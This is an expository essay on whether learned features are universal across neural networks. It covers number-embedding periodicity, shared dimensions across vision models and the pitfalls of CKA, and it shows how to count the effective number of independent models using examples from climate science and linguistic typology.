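In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the ingredients behind a single internal feature. A language model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, the token's embedding. Earlier researchers had found patterns in the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 that repeat with periods of 2, 5 and 10. A pattern with period 10 gives the embeddings of 7, 17 and 27 something in common.

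The standard way to find such patterns is the Fourier transform. With x(n) as the embedding of the number n, and N = 1,000 numbers, it is

F(ν) = (1/√N) · Σ x(n) · e^(−2πiνn),

where the sum runs over all n. A pattern that repeats every T numbers produces a spike in the size of F at the frequency ν = 1/T.

Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every trained system they examined. These included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, language models with other architectures, such as Mamba, and two older methods, GloVe and FastText, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that occur near it. They also found the spikes when they applied the same transform to counts of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others.

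The spikes are therefore very weak evidence that models learn anything about numbers beyond how common they are. In Stegenga and Menon's terms, the spikes have a likelihood ratio close to 1, and examining more models does not raise it.

A stricter test is whether a linear probe can read a number's last digit from its embedding. The score is Cohen's κ, which for T equally common answers is

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T),

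here multiplied by 100. Fu and colleagues trained three networks on the same 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, with Llama 3's tokenizer. One was a transformer. Another was a Gated DeltaNet, a modern recurrent network. The last was an LSTM, a recurrent design from the 1990s. The probe scored 85 on the transformer, which means that it got about 87% of the last digits right, and 78 on the Gated DeltaNet. On the LSTM it did no better than guessing, although the LSTM's power at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

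Anyone who had judged these networks by their spikes alone would have declared the feature universal.

### How a strong pattern can be unreadable

Fu and colleagues prove that a spike is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to succeed. When numbers are grouped by last digit, the Fourier power at period 10 and its harmonics (frequencies 1/10, 2/10, ..., 9/10) determines how far apart the ten groups' averages are. If that power is zero, the averages coincide and a linear probe has nothing to use. But the power doesn't depend on how widely each group is scattered around its average, so a probe can still fail when the averages differ.

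One of their examples places every number on a line, at the position

5 × (last digit) + B × (the number without its last digit).

If B is 0.03, the numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 38, and those ending in 8 start at 40, so the ten groups are easy to tell apart. If B is 31, the numbers ending in 7 lie at 35, 66, 97 and so on up to 3,104, mixed in with the others. The power at period 10 is the same in both cases, because it depends only on the first term. But a linear classifier can only cut the line into ten stretches, one for each digit, and when B is 31 it gets about 11% right.

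The LSTM's embeddings resemble the second case. In the direction that best separates the last digits, the ratio of between-group spread to within-group spread was about a hundred times smaller than in the transformer.

### Which part of the data matters

Fu and colleagues next kept the transformer fixed and damaged its training data. To limit how many numbers the model could relate to one another, they divided the text into segments and stopped the model from attending across the boundaries. In other runs, they cut all text into short windows. They also tried replacing the numbers in a document with a run of numbers from other documents, which kept the number sequences realistic but broke their connection to the surrounding words, and replacing every number with one drawn at random according to how often each number occurs overall.

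| Change | What the model can no longer learn from | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers per segment | Some relations between numbers | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | Distant context | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers per segment | Most relations between numbers | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | All but very near context | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | All but very near context | 47.4 |
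| 1 number per segment | All relations between numbers | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | Everything but the previous token | 40.6 |
| Numbers from other documents | Relations between numbers and words | 28.8 |
| Numbers redrawn at random | Everything but frequency | Chance |

The spikes survived every change. The last digit became gradually harder to read, so its readability doesn't depend on any single signal in the data. The words around a number seem to matter most, since breaking the connection between numbers and those words reduced readability more than removing all relations between numbers.

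A segment with only one number is shorter than the original text, so the model loses distant context along with the other numbers. The fall from 85.4 to 45.0 therefore probably overstates how much the model learns from relations between numbers.

The feature may also be useful. When Fu and colleagues trained the models further on addition problems, the one first trained on unaltered text learned faster than the one first trained on text whose numbers they had redrawn at random. However, the second model had never seen numbers that fit their context, which could have slowed its learning for reasons unrelated to the feature.

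### Architecture and optimizer

A difference in optimizers complicates the comparison between the transformer and the LSTM. The networks that scored 85 and 78 were trained with Muon, a recent optimizer, and the LSTM with the more common AdamW. Fu and colleagues trained the other architectures with both optimizers. The table gives κ for the last digit.

| Architecture | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
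| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | – | About 0 |

The optimizer can't explain the LSTM's failure, because the other architectures all scored about 70 or more with AdamW. But it does affect which architecture scores highest, which is the transformer with Muon and Mamba-2 with AdamW. A study that compared architectures with only one of these optimizers would have given a confident but partly wrong answer. The effect of one ingredient can depend on how the others are set, so changing one at a time only shows its effect in that setting. The smaller gaps may not mean much, since the averages appear to cover repeated fits of the probe and not repeated training runs.

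"Architecture" also combines several ingredients. The LSTM had no residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that information can pass through unchanged. The other three designs have them as standard. When Fu and colleagues added residual connections to the LSTM, κ for the last digit rose from chance to 39, and κ for whether a number is odd or even rose to 85. Something else must explain the rest of the gap between the LSTM and the other designs. The LSTM also had only 101 million weights outside its embeddings, compared with 185 to 189 million in the other networks, though cutting it from 12 layers to 4 did not change its scores.

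Transformers use attention and Mamba-2 is recurrent, but both have residual connections. If those connections help make the last digit readable, their agreement has a shared architectural cause and is weaker evidence of universality.

### The tokenizer

To test the tokenizer's role, Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on only addition problems, using two optimizers and two seeds for each. Llama 3's tokenizer splits long numbers into blocks of three digits. When the problems had numbers of up to nine digits, all the networks developed the same spikes, and probes for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect. When every number and sum was below 1,000, and so fit into one token, the patterns varied with the optimizer and the seed, and the probes stayed near chance. Of the two networks trained with AdamW in this second setting, one suddenly learned to solve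 new problems and the other never did.

Their explanation starts from how addition works on blocks. If *a*, *b* and *c* are matching blocks of the two numbers and their sum, then

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000,

where "mod 1000" means the remainder after dividing by 1,000. Adding the blocks 700 and 800, for example, gives 500 and a carry. The network must therefore learn that the numbers wrap around at 1,000. It uses the same embeddings to read its input and to choose its output, so this requirement shapes them directly. Since 1,000 is 2³ × 5³, the periods 2, 5 and 10 fit into it. Sums below 1,000 never wrap around, so nothing favours these periods.

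Nine-digit problems differ from three-digit problems in more than token count. A cleaner experiment used the same six-digit problems with two tokenizers, one that splits numbers into blocks of three digits and one that gives most numbers a single token. Only the networks with three-digit blocks learned the periods. But a tokenizer with a token for every number up to six digits needs about a million number tokens instead of a thousand, so each one appears far less often in training. That could also have stopped the pattern from forming.

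The numeral system also matters. Networks trained on addition in base 10 learned remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10, and those trained in base 15 learned remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15. Networks trained in base 16 learned none of the expected remainders. Fu and colleagues explain this by the fact that 10 and 15, unlike 16, are products of two smaller numbers with no common factor, which lets the network split the problem into two smaller ones. This explanation fits the three results, but it is hard to reconcile with their account of blocks, which would predict a period of 2 in base 16 because 2 divides 16.

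Whether shared decimal notation makes the models' agreement about numbers less convincing depends on the claim. If the claim is about networks that learn from human writing, decimal notation is part of the task, so sharing it does not weaken the evidence. If the claim is that any network that handles quantities will discover periods of 2, 5 and 10, decimal notation is a shared cause of the agreement, and adding more models trained on ordinary text would not remove it.

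Released models alone would not have revealed any of this. Fu and colleagues also probed eight released models, from GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion. For remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10, κ was above 98 in all eight. Results for 3 were less consistent, with κ at chance in GPT-2, 48.5 in Falcon-Mamba-7B and 99.8 in Llama-3-8B. For 7, only DeepSeek-V3 scored well above chance, at 84.4. Mamba did as well as the transformers on the last digit, so from these eight models, which do not include an LSTM, one would conclude that architecture hardly matters for it.

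### What 162 vision models have in common

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) looked for ingredients that could explain which features recur across 162 existing vision models. For each model, they recorded the activations in its next-to-last layer for 22,248 photographs of objects and calculated how similar the model made every pair of photographs. They then broke each model's table of similarities into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a value of zero or more. A food dimension, for example, would have high values for pictures of bread and fruit.

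To compare two models, they paired up the 50 dimensions of one with those of the other in the way that gave the best total match. The universality score of dimension *k* in model *m* is its average match over the other 161 models:

U(m, k) = (1/161) · Σ cos²(w, w′),

where w is the dimension's list of values and w′ is the list of its partner in another model. They also corrected the score for the agreement that would occur if the photographs were shuffled. Scores ran from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs on a single model agree at a median of 0.84, so even the most universal dimension reached only about 64% of what was achievable.

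People could understand most of the dimensions that recurred. Volunteers recruited online looked at the top photographs for 1,059 dimensions and found no common theme in 78% of the low-scoring dimensions, compared with 4% of the high-scoring ones. Most of the high-scoring dimensions grouped objects by meaning, such as animals or food. However, the universal dimensions were no more important than those specific to one model, as measured by how much they contributed to the model's table of similarities.

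Mahner and colleagues then averaged the scores of each model's 50 dimensions and compared groups of models that differed mainly in one ingredient.

| Ingredient varied | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 trained to classify ImageNet photographs | No significant effect (p = 0.33) |
| Objective | 23 ResNet-50s trained on the same images for different visual tasks | Clear effect; tasks that involve recognising objects or scenes gave the highest scores |
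| Objective | 10 ResNet-50s trained without labels | Large difference, but not significant after correction (p = 0.065) |
| Objective | 9 transformers trained on the same images, with or without captions | Not significant (p = 0.43) |
| Dataset size | 6 trained on ImageNet-1K and 6 on the larger ImageNet-21K | No effect |

Model size and accuracy on ImageNet did not predict universality either. The researchers conclude that no single ingredient accounts for it.

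This conclusion is right about the large comparisons but less secure about the small ones. A test with nine or ten models will miss all but very strong effects, and the estimated effect in the group trained without labels was large. Two results also suggest that the content of the data matters, even if its quantity doesn't. Among four otherwise similar models, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106. All the ResNet-50s in the task comparison also scored low, with group averages from 0.05 to 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for the whole collection. Even those trained to recognise objects or scenes were well below the median, so their training images may partly explain the low scores.

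A comparison between models also can't detect the effect of an ingredient they all share. Nearly all 162 models learned from photographs that people took, usually of things that interest people. If this shared source produces the universal dimensions, architecture, objective and dataset size would all appear to make little difference. Mahner and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that their models are biased towards tasks that humans find useful.

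### Does the choice of models change the ranking?

Mahner and colleagues checked whether their scores depend on which models they included. When they recalculated the scores on random subsets of 32 models, the ranking correlated with the original at 0.97. When they left out whole model families, the correlation was 0.83.

The figure of 0.97 shows that 32 models are enough to estimate what is typical of these 162, but it isn't strong evidence that universality is a general property, because it doesn't show whether the 162 are typical of other models. Random subsets have roughly the same mix of models as the full collection. If 60% of the 162 had learned from ImageNet, so would about 60% of each subset.

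Removing whole families is a harder test because it changes the mix of models, and the correlation fell, as expected. But the study's families are mostly architectures, such as ResNet and ViT (a transformer for images), so removing all the ResNets still leaves dozens of other models trained on ImageNet. Testing whether the ranking depends on ImageNet would mean removing every model trained on it.

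Macaques and people provide a comparison from outside the collection of models. Models with more universal dimensions better predicted neural activity recorded in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques, an area involved in recognising objects (r = 0.74). They also better predicted which of three pictures people would pick as the odd one out (r = 0.76). These correlations treat the 162 models as independent, so a few large groups of similar models could account for much of them. Comparing dimensions within each model avoids this problem. Mahner and colleagues split each model's dimensions into a more universal and a less universal half. The more universal half better predicted the macaques' neural activity. It also predicted human choices correctly 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing.

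A macaque shares no weights, optimizer or training files with a vision model, so its brain is a much more independent sample than another network. The human data are less independent, because many of the models learned from categories that people had assigned, and people use the same categories when they judge which object is the odd one out. The relationship remained after controlling for how closely each model's dimensions follow object categories, which weakens this objection but does not eliminate it. People also chose the photographs in the models' training sets. Further training nine models to match human similarity judgments increased universality in eight of them. This may be because human judgments capture something true about objects, or because models become more typical when they receive more of the human influence that most models already have.

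### Why studies name different ingredients

Other researchers have each singled out a different ingredient. Ciernik and colleagues (2024) found that the training objective mattered most, while Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found the greatest differences between models trained on different datasets. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, concludes that, by one measure, architecture predicts similarity better than a model's developer or data.

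The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Ciernik and colleagues examined whether models that look similar on one set of images also look similar on others. This consistency could depend strongly on the objective even if the number of shared dimensions did not. Their findings don't conflict with those of Mahner and colleagues, who also found a clear effect of objective in one of their groups. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured errors rather than features.

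Cárdenas Piepereit's result about architecture comes from four language models, only one of which, FLAN-T5, has a part that reads text in both directions. The others, Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, read from left to right, so each token's representation depends only on the tokens before it. In the middle layers, pairs of left-to-right models had CKA scores of 0.16 to 0.42, and pairs that included FLAN-T5 scored 0.11 or less. A small network trained to translate one model's activations into another's picked the right match out of 20 in 45% to 50% of cases for the three left-to-right pairs tested, but did no better than guessing when the target was FLAN-T5.

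All four models come from different companies, so the study has no pair from the same developer and can't show that developer matters less than architecture. It also can't show that reading direction sets FLAN-T5 apart, since FLAN-T5 has a different developer, training text and objective too. With another measure of similarity, the scores of the two kinds of pair overlapped, so the evidence for an effect of architecture also depends on the measure.

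Any study of already released models has trouble separating the effects of their ingredients, because developers pick combinations that work well or suit their purposes. In the collection used by Mahner and colleagues, for example, every model trained on a set of images listed as "Random-1B" is a RegNet (a type of image network) trained without labels. If these models turned out to be unusual, nobody could tell whether the images or the training method was responsible. A statistical model can adjust for several ingredients at once, as Kim and colleagues' regression on language models did, but only if the collection contains enough models in which those ingredients occur separately.

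When only one ingredient varies, it is often because one group trained a set of models for that purpose, but these models are usually small. The networks that Fu and colleagues trained have about 300 million parameters. On the last digit they scored lower than GPT-2, which has fewer parameters, so parts of the training setup that the experiment did not vary may matter.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

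All these comparisons assume that models are similar because of what they learned. Networks with random weights test this directly, because they have learned nothing. The results so far seem to contradict each other.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models on reasoning problems. The average CKA was 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. They conclude that much of the similarity reported between language models comes from architecture rather than learning. Cárdenas Piepereit found an even larger gap for one pair of models but got the opposite result with a nearest-neighbour measure. In Mahner and colleagues' vision study, untrained networks scored close to the lowest possible value.

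| Study | Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usama and Chang, language models | CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Cárdenas Piepereit, Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 | CKA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |
| Cárdenas Piepereit, Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 | Shared nearest neighbours | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |
| Mahner and colleagues, vision models | Universality score | Near 0 | Up to 0.54 |

The middle two rows use the same networks and inputs but different measures. CKA depends on the distances between all the inputs, whereas the nearest-neighbour measure takes each input, finds the inputs closest to it in each network, and counts how many are the same.

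The standard form of CKA gives high scores to unrelated networks when there are few inputs. Suppose two networks with *p* and *q* dimensions produce completely random activations for *n* inputs. Their expected CKA is roughly

√( pq / ((p + n)(q + n)) ).

Two networks with random representations of 1,000 dimensions each would score about 0.95 on 50 inputs and about 0.17 on 5,000. In a space with many dimensions, random points are all about equally far from one another. Two networks that space their inputs this evenly have nearly the same arrangement, even if neither has learned anything about the inputs. Cárdenas Piepereit used 24 pairs of words, so the score of about 0.8 for untrained networks may be largely due to this effect. Nearest neighbours are not affected in the same way. If the points are random, tiny differences in distance determine which are nearest, and these differences are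 random too, so the two networks share few neighbours.

Another effect lowers the CKA scores of trained networks. Cárdenas Piepereit suggests that a few dimensions with very large values dominate the calculation in trained language models. Two networks could arrange words in similar ways but still score low because these dimensions don't match.

It would therefore be wrong to subtract one score from the other and call the difference the effect of learning, or to conclude from an untrained score of 0.864 that architecture explains most of the similarity between trained models. But the untrained score does mean that a high CKA between two trained models is not enough to show that they learned the same thing. For example, Usama and Chang report an average CKA of 0.897 between trained models on the problems that most of the models got wrong, but their untrained models scored nearly as high.

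The near-zero result for vision models is more reassuring because Mahner and colleagues' score subtracts the agreement expected from shuffled photographs. Random noise and the photographs' raw pixels also scored near the bottom, so the score does not simply reflect obvious visual similarities between the photographs.

Comparing trained models with an untrained network can miss other ways in which a measure can mislead. For example, an untrained model gives each number a random embedding, so its number embeddings would have no spikes. The comparison would then suggest that trained models had learned something about numbers. The table of how often each number occurs in the training text was the more revealing baseline, because it contained the shared cause without any learning beyond counting.

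## How many independent models is a collection worth?

Thirty language models that descend from four ancestors count as fewer than thirty independent samples. The effective number of models is the number of unrelated models they are equivalent to.

### The effective number for an average

Suppose researchers measure one quantity in each of *n* models, such as the share of a reference network's features that also occur in it. They then use the average as an estimate for a whole population of networks. Each model deviates from the population's average by some amount. Let σ² be the variance of these deviations and *r*ᵢⱼ the correlation between the deviations of models *i* and *j*, which is 1 when a model is paired with itself. The variance of the average is then

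(σ²/n²) · Σ rᵢⱼ,

where the sum runs over all *n*² combinations, including the self-pairs. For *m* unrelated models only the self-pairs contribute, and the variance is σ²/*m*. The effective number is the value of *m* that makes the two variances equal:

n_eff = n² / Σ rᵢⱼ.

The effective number falls from 30 for thirty unrelated models, which give a sum of 30, to 1 for thirty identical copies, which give a sum of 900.

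If every pair of models has the same correlation *r*, the formula becomes *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). As *n* grows, this approaches 1/*r*, so at a correlation of 0.5 no collection is worth more than two independent models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a paper on panels of language models that judge answers, derives a similar ceiling for judges with correlated errors. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula because people interviewed in one village tend to resemble one another.

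An invented collection of 30 models has families of 12, 9, 6 and 3, with a correlation of 0.9 between models in the same family and none between families. In the family of 12, the 12 self-pairs count as 1 each and the 132 ordered pairs of different models count as 0.9 each, which adds up to 130.8. The other families contribute 73.8, 33 and 8.4. The total is 246, so the collection is worth 30²/246, or about 3.7 independent models. If models from different families also correlate at 0.5, the remaining 630 ordered pairs add 315, and the collection is worth 30²/561, or about 1.6 independent models.

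Keeping one model from each of the four unrelated families and discarding the other 26 would raise the effective number from 3.7 to 4.0, because the plain average of all 30 gives the family of 12 too much weight. Adding a thirteenth model to that family would lower the plain average's effective number to 3.6. Averaging within each family first and then across the four families makes the best use of all 30 models, with an effective number of 4.4.

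Whether 3.7 or 1.6 is the right figure depends on which networks the claim covers. Suppose the families correlate at 0.5 because all thirty models learned from one web archive. If the claim covers only networks trained on that archive, the archive's influence is part of the population average, and the figure is 3.7. If the claim also covers networks trained on other text, the archive shifts all thirty models away from the population average in the same direction, and the figure is 1.6.

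### Counting patterns of variation

Another formula starts from the table of correlations between all the models. Such a table can be split into independent patterns of variation, and the eigenvalue λ of each pattern is the amount of variation that it accounts for. The effective number is

(Σλ)² / Σλ².

If a single pattern accounts for everything, the result is 1. If *n* patterns matter equally, it is *n*.

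In the invented collection with unrelated families, each of the four families produces one large eigenvalue: 10.9, 8.2, 5.5 and 2.8. The other 26 eigenvalues are 0.1 each. The eigenvalues sum to 30 and their squares sum to 224.4, so the effective number is 30²/224.4, or 4.0. With a correlation of 0.5 between families, the effective number is 2.4.

| Correlation between families | Formula for an average | Eigenvalue formula |
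|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared correlations, so the eigenvalue formula is the formula for an average with every *r* replaced by *r*². Squaring makes weak correlations much smaller. A thousand models with a correlation of 0.1 between every pair count as 91 under the eigenvalue formula, but their average is only as precise as that of 9.9 unrelated models. The formula for an average is the relevant one for claims about how common a feature is. The eigenvalue formula is useful for finding how many distinct groups a collection contains.

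### Twenty-four climate models

Pennell and Reichler removed the error common to their 24 climate models, then applied the eigenvalue formula to the correlations between the models' maps of the remaining error. On average across all the climate quantities, the 24 models were equivalent to about 7.5 independent ones.

They also tried a method that does not use eigenvalues, checking whether models with a large error at one place also tend to have a large error at a distant one. These correlations vary around an average by chance, and they vary more when there are fewer independent models. The observed variation was what about nine independent models would produce. Extrapolating from smaller subsets, the researchers estimated that one more model would add only 1% to 1.5% more information, compared with 4.2% for an independent one.

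With the common error included, the eigenvalue formula gave only three to four models. This lower figure is the better guide to how far to trust the models' average, since averaging cannot remove an error that all the models share. The figures of 7.5 and 9 measure the variety that remains when that error is excluded.

The estimated number of independent models also depends on the quantity being compared. For single quantities it ranged from about 3 to about 15, with low values for smooth fields such as temperature high in the atmosphere and high values for patchy ones such as precipitation. Pennell and Reichler attribute this to small-scale patterns, which leave room for more different outcomes. Chance may also contribute. A smooth map has few independent places, so the error maps of two unrelated models can correlate quite strongly by accident. Squaring the correlations makes accidental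 negative ones count as well as positive ones. If 24 unrelated models were compared at only 20 independent places, the eigenvalue formula would give about 11 independent models. The researchers report that both methods were reliable on artificial data, but the same problem arises when networks are compared on a small number of inputs.

### Sixteen language models

Estimates for collections of language models have been very low. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the formula for an average to the errors of nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one statement follows from another, and finds that the nine are worth about two independent models. The paper limits this figure to those judges and that dataset. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a corrected correlation of about 0.65 among 15 models on Fermi problems, which implies that the 15 are worth 1.5 and that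 adding more similar models would not bring the total above 1.54.

Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026), in *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, studied a task with no single correct answer. They asked sixteen models from ten families to write an interpretation of fifteen fictional psychotherapy cases, thirty times each. An embedding model turned every text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers calculated how similar the sixteen texts in each run were to one another. From the eigenvalues of this table they computed the Vendi Score,

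exp(−Σ p · ln p), with p = λ/n,

which they call the effective number of voices. It is 1 if all the texts have the same meaning and 16 if they have nothing in common.

The sixteen models had an average of 1.69 effective voices. Sixteen texts by a single model about the same case had 1.43, so fifteen further models added about a quarter of a voice. This difference is probably an underestimate, because the single-model texts came from runs whose instructions listed the ten schools of therapy to choose from in different orders, which made the texts more varied. The sixteen models in a run all saw the same order.

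The choice among the ten schools explains little of the similarity. In the quarter of runs where the models agreed least on a school, they had 1.70 effective voices, compared with 1.64 in the quarter where they agreed most.

However, 1.69 is not an effective number of models in the sense of the earlier formulas. Texts of the same length and format about the same patient will be similar whoever writes them, so sixteen unrelated authors would score far below 16. To interpret the figure, we would need to know what sixteen therapists writing separately would score. The Vendi Score also gives small eigenvalues more weight than the eigenvalue formula does. For the invented collection of thirty models with unrelated families, the Vendi Score would be 5.7, while the eigenvalue formula gives 4.0. In the sixteen-model study, the largest eigenvalue held 91% of the total on average, which gives about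 1.2 by the eigenvalue formula.

### Why similarity cannot supply the correlations

To use any of these formulas in a test of universality, researchers need correlations between models. They cannot estimate these correlations from the similarity of the models' features, because that would also discount real convergence. If all networks learned the same features, the effective number of models would fall towards 1, even if the networks were trained in complete isolation.

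*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates how many independent evaluations five language models provide, but it uses their votes instead of their errors, so it treats agreement on correct answers as dependence. The models voted on whether software packages involve cryptography, and about 8% of the votes were yes. If the models had voted independently at that rate, the number of yes votes per package would have had a variance of 0.38. The observed variance was 1.17, about 3.1 times as large, and the paper concludes that the five votes were worth 5/3.1, or 1.6, independent evaluations. By the same calculation, five models that made no errors would be worth exactly one evaluation, because they would all vote the same way on every package.

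Climate scientists ran into this problem with ClimWIP, a weighting scheme that gives less weight to models that are inaccurate or too similar to others. Merrifield, Brunner and colleagues explain in *Climate model Selection by Independence, Performance, and Spread (ClimSIPS) for regional applications* that early versions measured accuracy and similarity from the same climate variables. Critics worried that as models improved, the scheme would treat their justified agreement as dependence. Later versions measure similarity from separate variables, the absolute values of surface temperature and air pressure around the globe. Modelling centres have mostly tried to match changes in temperature, not its absolute level, so two models that agree closely on the absolute level are probably related. Merrifield and colleagues warn that this marker will stop working if centres begin adjusting their models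 to match absolute values.

To tell whether models are related, universality researchers need a marker that the task gives networks no reason to share. The order of a network's hidden units is one such marker, which Zhu and colleagues used to detect copied weights. Documented training recipes also work, because they record a shared tokenizer or dataset whether or not the resulting features match.

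Errors are another source of evidence about whether models are independent, because learning the truth does not by itself lead two models to make the same errors. But correlated errors in answers are only a rough guide to correlations between internal features.

Neither source gives an exact number. A recipe can show that two models share a tokenizer, but not how strongly this correlates their representations of dates, for example. Researchers can calculate the effective number of models assuming low correlations and again assuming high ones, then report both results, such as the 3.7 and 1.6 for the invented collection. A conclusion that holds only for the higher figure depends on assuming that the families are unrelated.

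### Pairs are not samples

Many universality studies compare models two at a time, which makes their samples look much larger than they are. Mahner and colleagues studied 162 vision models, which form 162 × 161 / 2 = 13,041 pairs. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.904 over 406 pairs of language models, but those pairs come from only 29 models. Each model takes part in 28 pairs, so one unusual model lowers 28 scores.

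A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose the similarity of models *i* and *j* is

sᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + aⱼ,

where μ is the average similarity in the population and *a* is how typical each model is, with variance *v*. A single score has variance 2*v*. The average over all the pairs of *n* models has variance 4*v*/*n*, which is what *n*/2 independent scores would give. Under this assumption, the 406 language-model pairs are worth 14.5 independent scores, and 13,041 pairs are worth 81, even if none of the models are related. The real figure is higher if much of the variation belongs to particular pairs and not to the models in them, and it is lower if some of the models come from the same family.

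*Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) tests whether a classifier transfers more easily between models that represent medical images more similarly. The study compares 18 models, which form 153 pairs. For one method of transfer, the correlation with similarity was 0.24, and a standard test that treats the pairs as independent gives p = 0.003. But the pairs are not independent, because each model appears in 17 of them. A delete-one-model jackknife, which recalculates the correlation with each model and all its pairs left out in turn, gave p = 0.271, so the correlation could easily be due to chance. For another method of transfer, the correlation was 0.625 and remained significant under the jackknife (p < 0.001).

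The same issue affects regressions that use pairs of models as observations. Trott used one to test what makes attention heads develop similarly in two Pythia models, and found stronger similarity between models of the same size and between larger models. His 630 pairs come from only 36 networks, nine seeds at each of four sizes, all from one suite.

Repeated runs can inflate a sample in the same way. Vega-Barbas and colleagues tested whether cases written to allow several interpretations led to more varied texts than cases that a shared school of therapy handles badly. They found a tiny difference of 0.02 effective voices in the opposite direction. The confidence interval excluded zero when they resampled individual runs but included zero when they resampled cases. The claim was about kinds of cases, so the sample size was fifteen cases, even though each was run thirty times.

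### One vote per family

A simple correction is to count each family once. Merrifield and colleagues did this for a recent generation of climate models, using temperature and pressure to decide which models were related and then checking the groups against published descriptions. The collection had 218 simulations from 37 named models, which fell into 19 groups. Seven of these were families of two to six models, and the other twelve were single models. Models in the same family often came from different institutions that had used the same atmospheric component.

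They then drew one model at random from each family, added the twelve single models, and calculated the median climate sensitivity (the warming from doubled carbon dioxide). Over 10,000 draws, the median fell by an average of 0.43 °C, to 3.44 °C, because several of the larger families happened to have high sensitivity. In the previous generation, 29 named models fell into 20 groups, but the same procedure lowered the median by only 0.11 °C. Related models distort a result only if their families differ in size and the larger ones have unusual values.

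Family boundaries are partly a matter of judgment. Merrifield and colleagues chose their similarity cutoff so that most of the recent models would not merge into one big family, and they acknowledge that the cutoff is subjective. Researchers who group networks by recipe will have to make similar decisions, such as whether a distilled student belongs with its teacher.

Suppose that in the invented collection, every model in the families of 12 and 9 has a certain feature and no model in the families of 6 and 3 does. Then 70% of the models have it, but only half of the families do. If the feature varied within families, researchers could repeatedly draw one random model from each family, as Merrifield and colleagues did, to see how much the result depends on which models they draw.

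That procedure keeps every family in every draw, so it does not show how much the result would change with new families. To estimate that, researchers can resample the families themselves, drawing four at random from the four with replacement. Only 35 different combinations are possible, so the resulting confidence interval is crude. Adding more models from the same four families would not improve it much.

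### What linguists gain from family trees

Linguists have the same problem, known as Galton's problem, when they look for properties that all or most human languages share. Spanish and Portuguese have similar grammars because both descend from Latin, so they are not two independent cases. A common solution is to include only one language per family, but this discards most of the data and all information about how languages change within families.

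In *Computational Typology*, Jäger (2026) compares three ways of analysing all the available languages. The first treats them as independent. The second groups them by family and estimates correlations separately between and within families. The third places them on a family tree, inferred from basic vocabulary, in which properties change gradually along the branches. Unlike the grouping, the tree reflects that Spanish is much closer to Portuguese than to Greek, although all three are in the same family.

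He applied all three to two proposed patterns. One is that languages with more speakers have more distinct sounds. The other is that languages that use prefixes tend to have prepositions ("in the house"), while those that use suffixes tend to have postpositions ("the house in").

| Treatment of languages | Speakers and sounds (1,182 languages) | Prefixes and prepositions (422 languages) |
|---|---|---|
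| Independent | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Grouped by family | 0.58 between families, −0.07 within | 0.71 between families, 0.50 within (very uncertain) |
| On a family tree | 0.58 between families, −0.04 along branches (could be zero) | 0.73 between families, 0.35 along branches |

Only one of the two patterns holds up when the tree is taken into account, though both would look well established if languages were independent. When a language develops more prefixes, it also tends to become more likely to have prepositions, and this has happened repeatedly in different branches. But languages whose number of speakers grows do not tend to gain sounds. Jäger concludes that the correlation between speakers and sounds across families comes from something else, probably geography and historical accident, though an influence too slow to show up within the lifetime of a family would be harder to rule out. For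 both patterns, the tree fit the data much better than the grouping did, and the grouping fit much better than independence.

The tree also affects estimates of how common a property is. A type of language can be common because languages often change into it and rarely out of it, because languages of that type happened to have many descendants, or because the earliest languages happened to be of that type. Only the first cause is evidence about language in general. Jäger and Wahle (2021), in *Phylogenetic typology*, estimated rates of change along the trees of 1,626 languages in 175 lineages, 81 of which had only one language in the sample. From these rates they calculated how common each type would be in the long run.

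| Word order | Share of languages | Share with equal weight per lineage | Estimated long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb before object, with prepositions | 54% | 28% | 23% |
| Object before verb, with postpositions | 42% | 66% | 61% |

Verb-first order with prepositions is therefore the most common combination among languages but the less common one among lineages, because it is widespread in several large families. Giving each lineage one vote came close to the long-run estimate with a much simpler calculation.

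Jäger and Wahle also tested a form of universality directly. For 28 pairs of word-order properties, they compared a model in which all lineages change at the same rates with one in which each lineage has its own rates. The shared rates fitted better in every case, and decisively in 27. To check how well each model predicted new data, they left out whole lineages at a time, since fitting the model to related languages would have made the prediction too easy.

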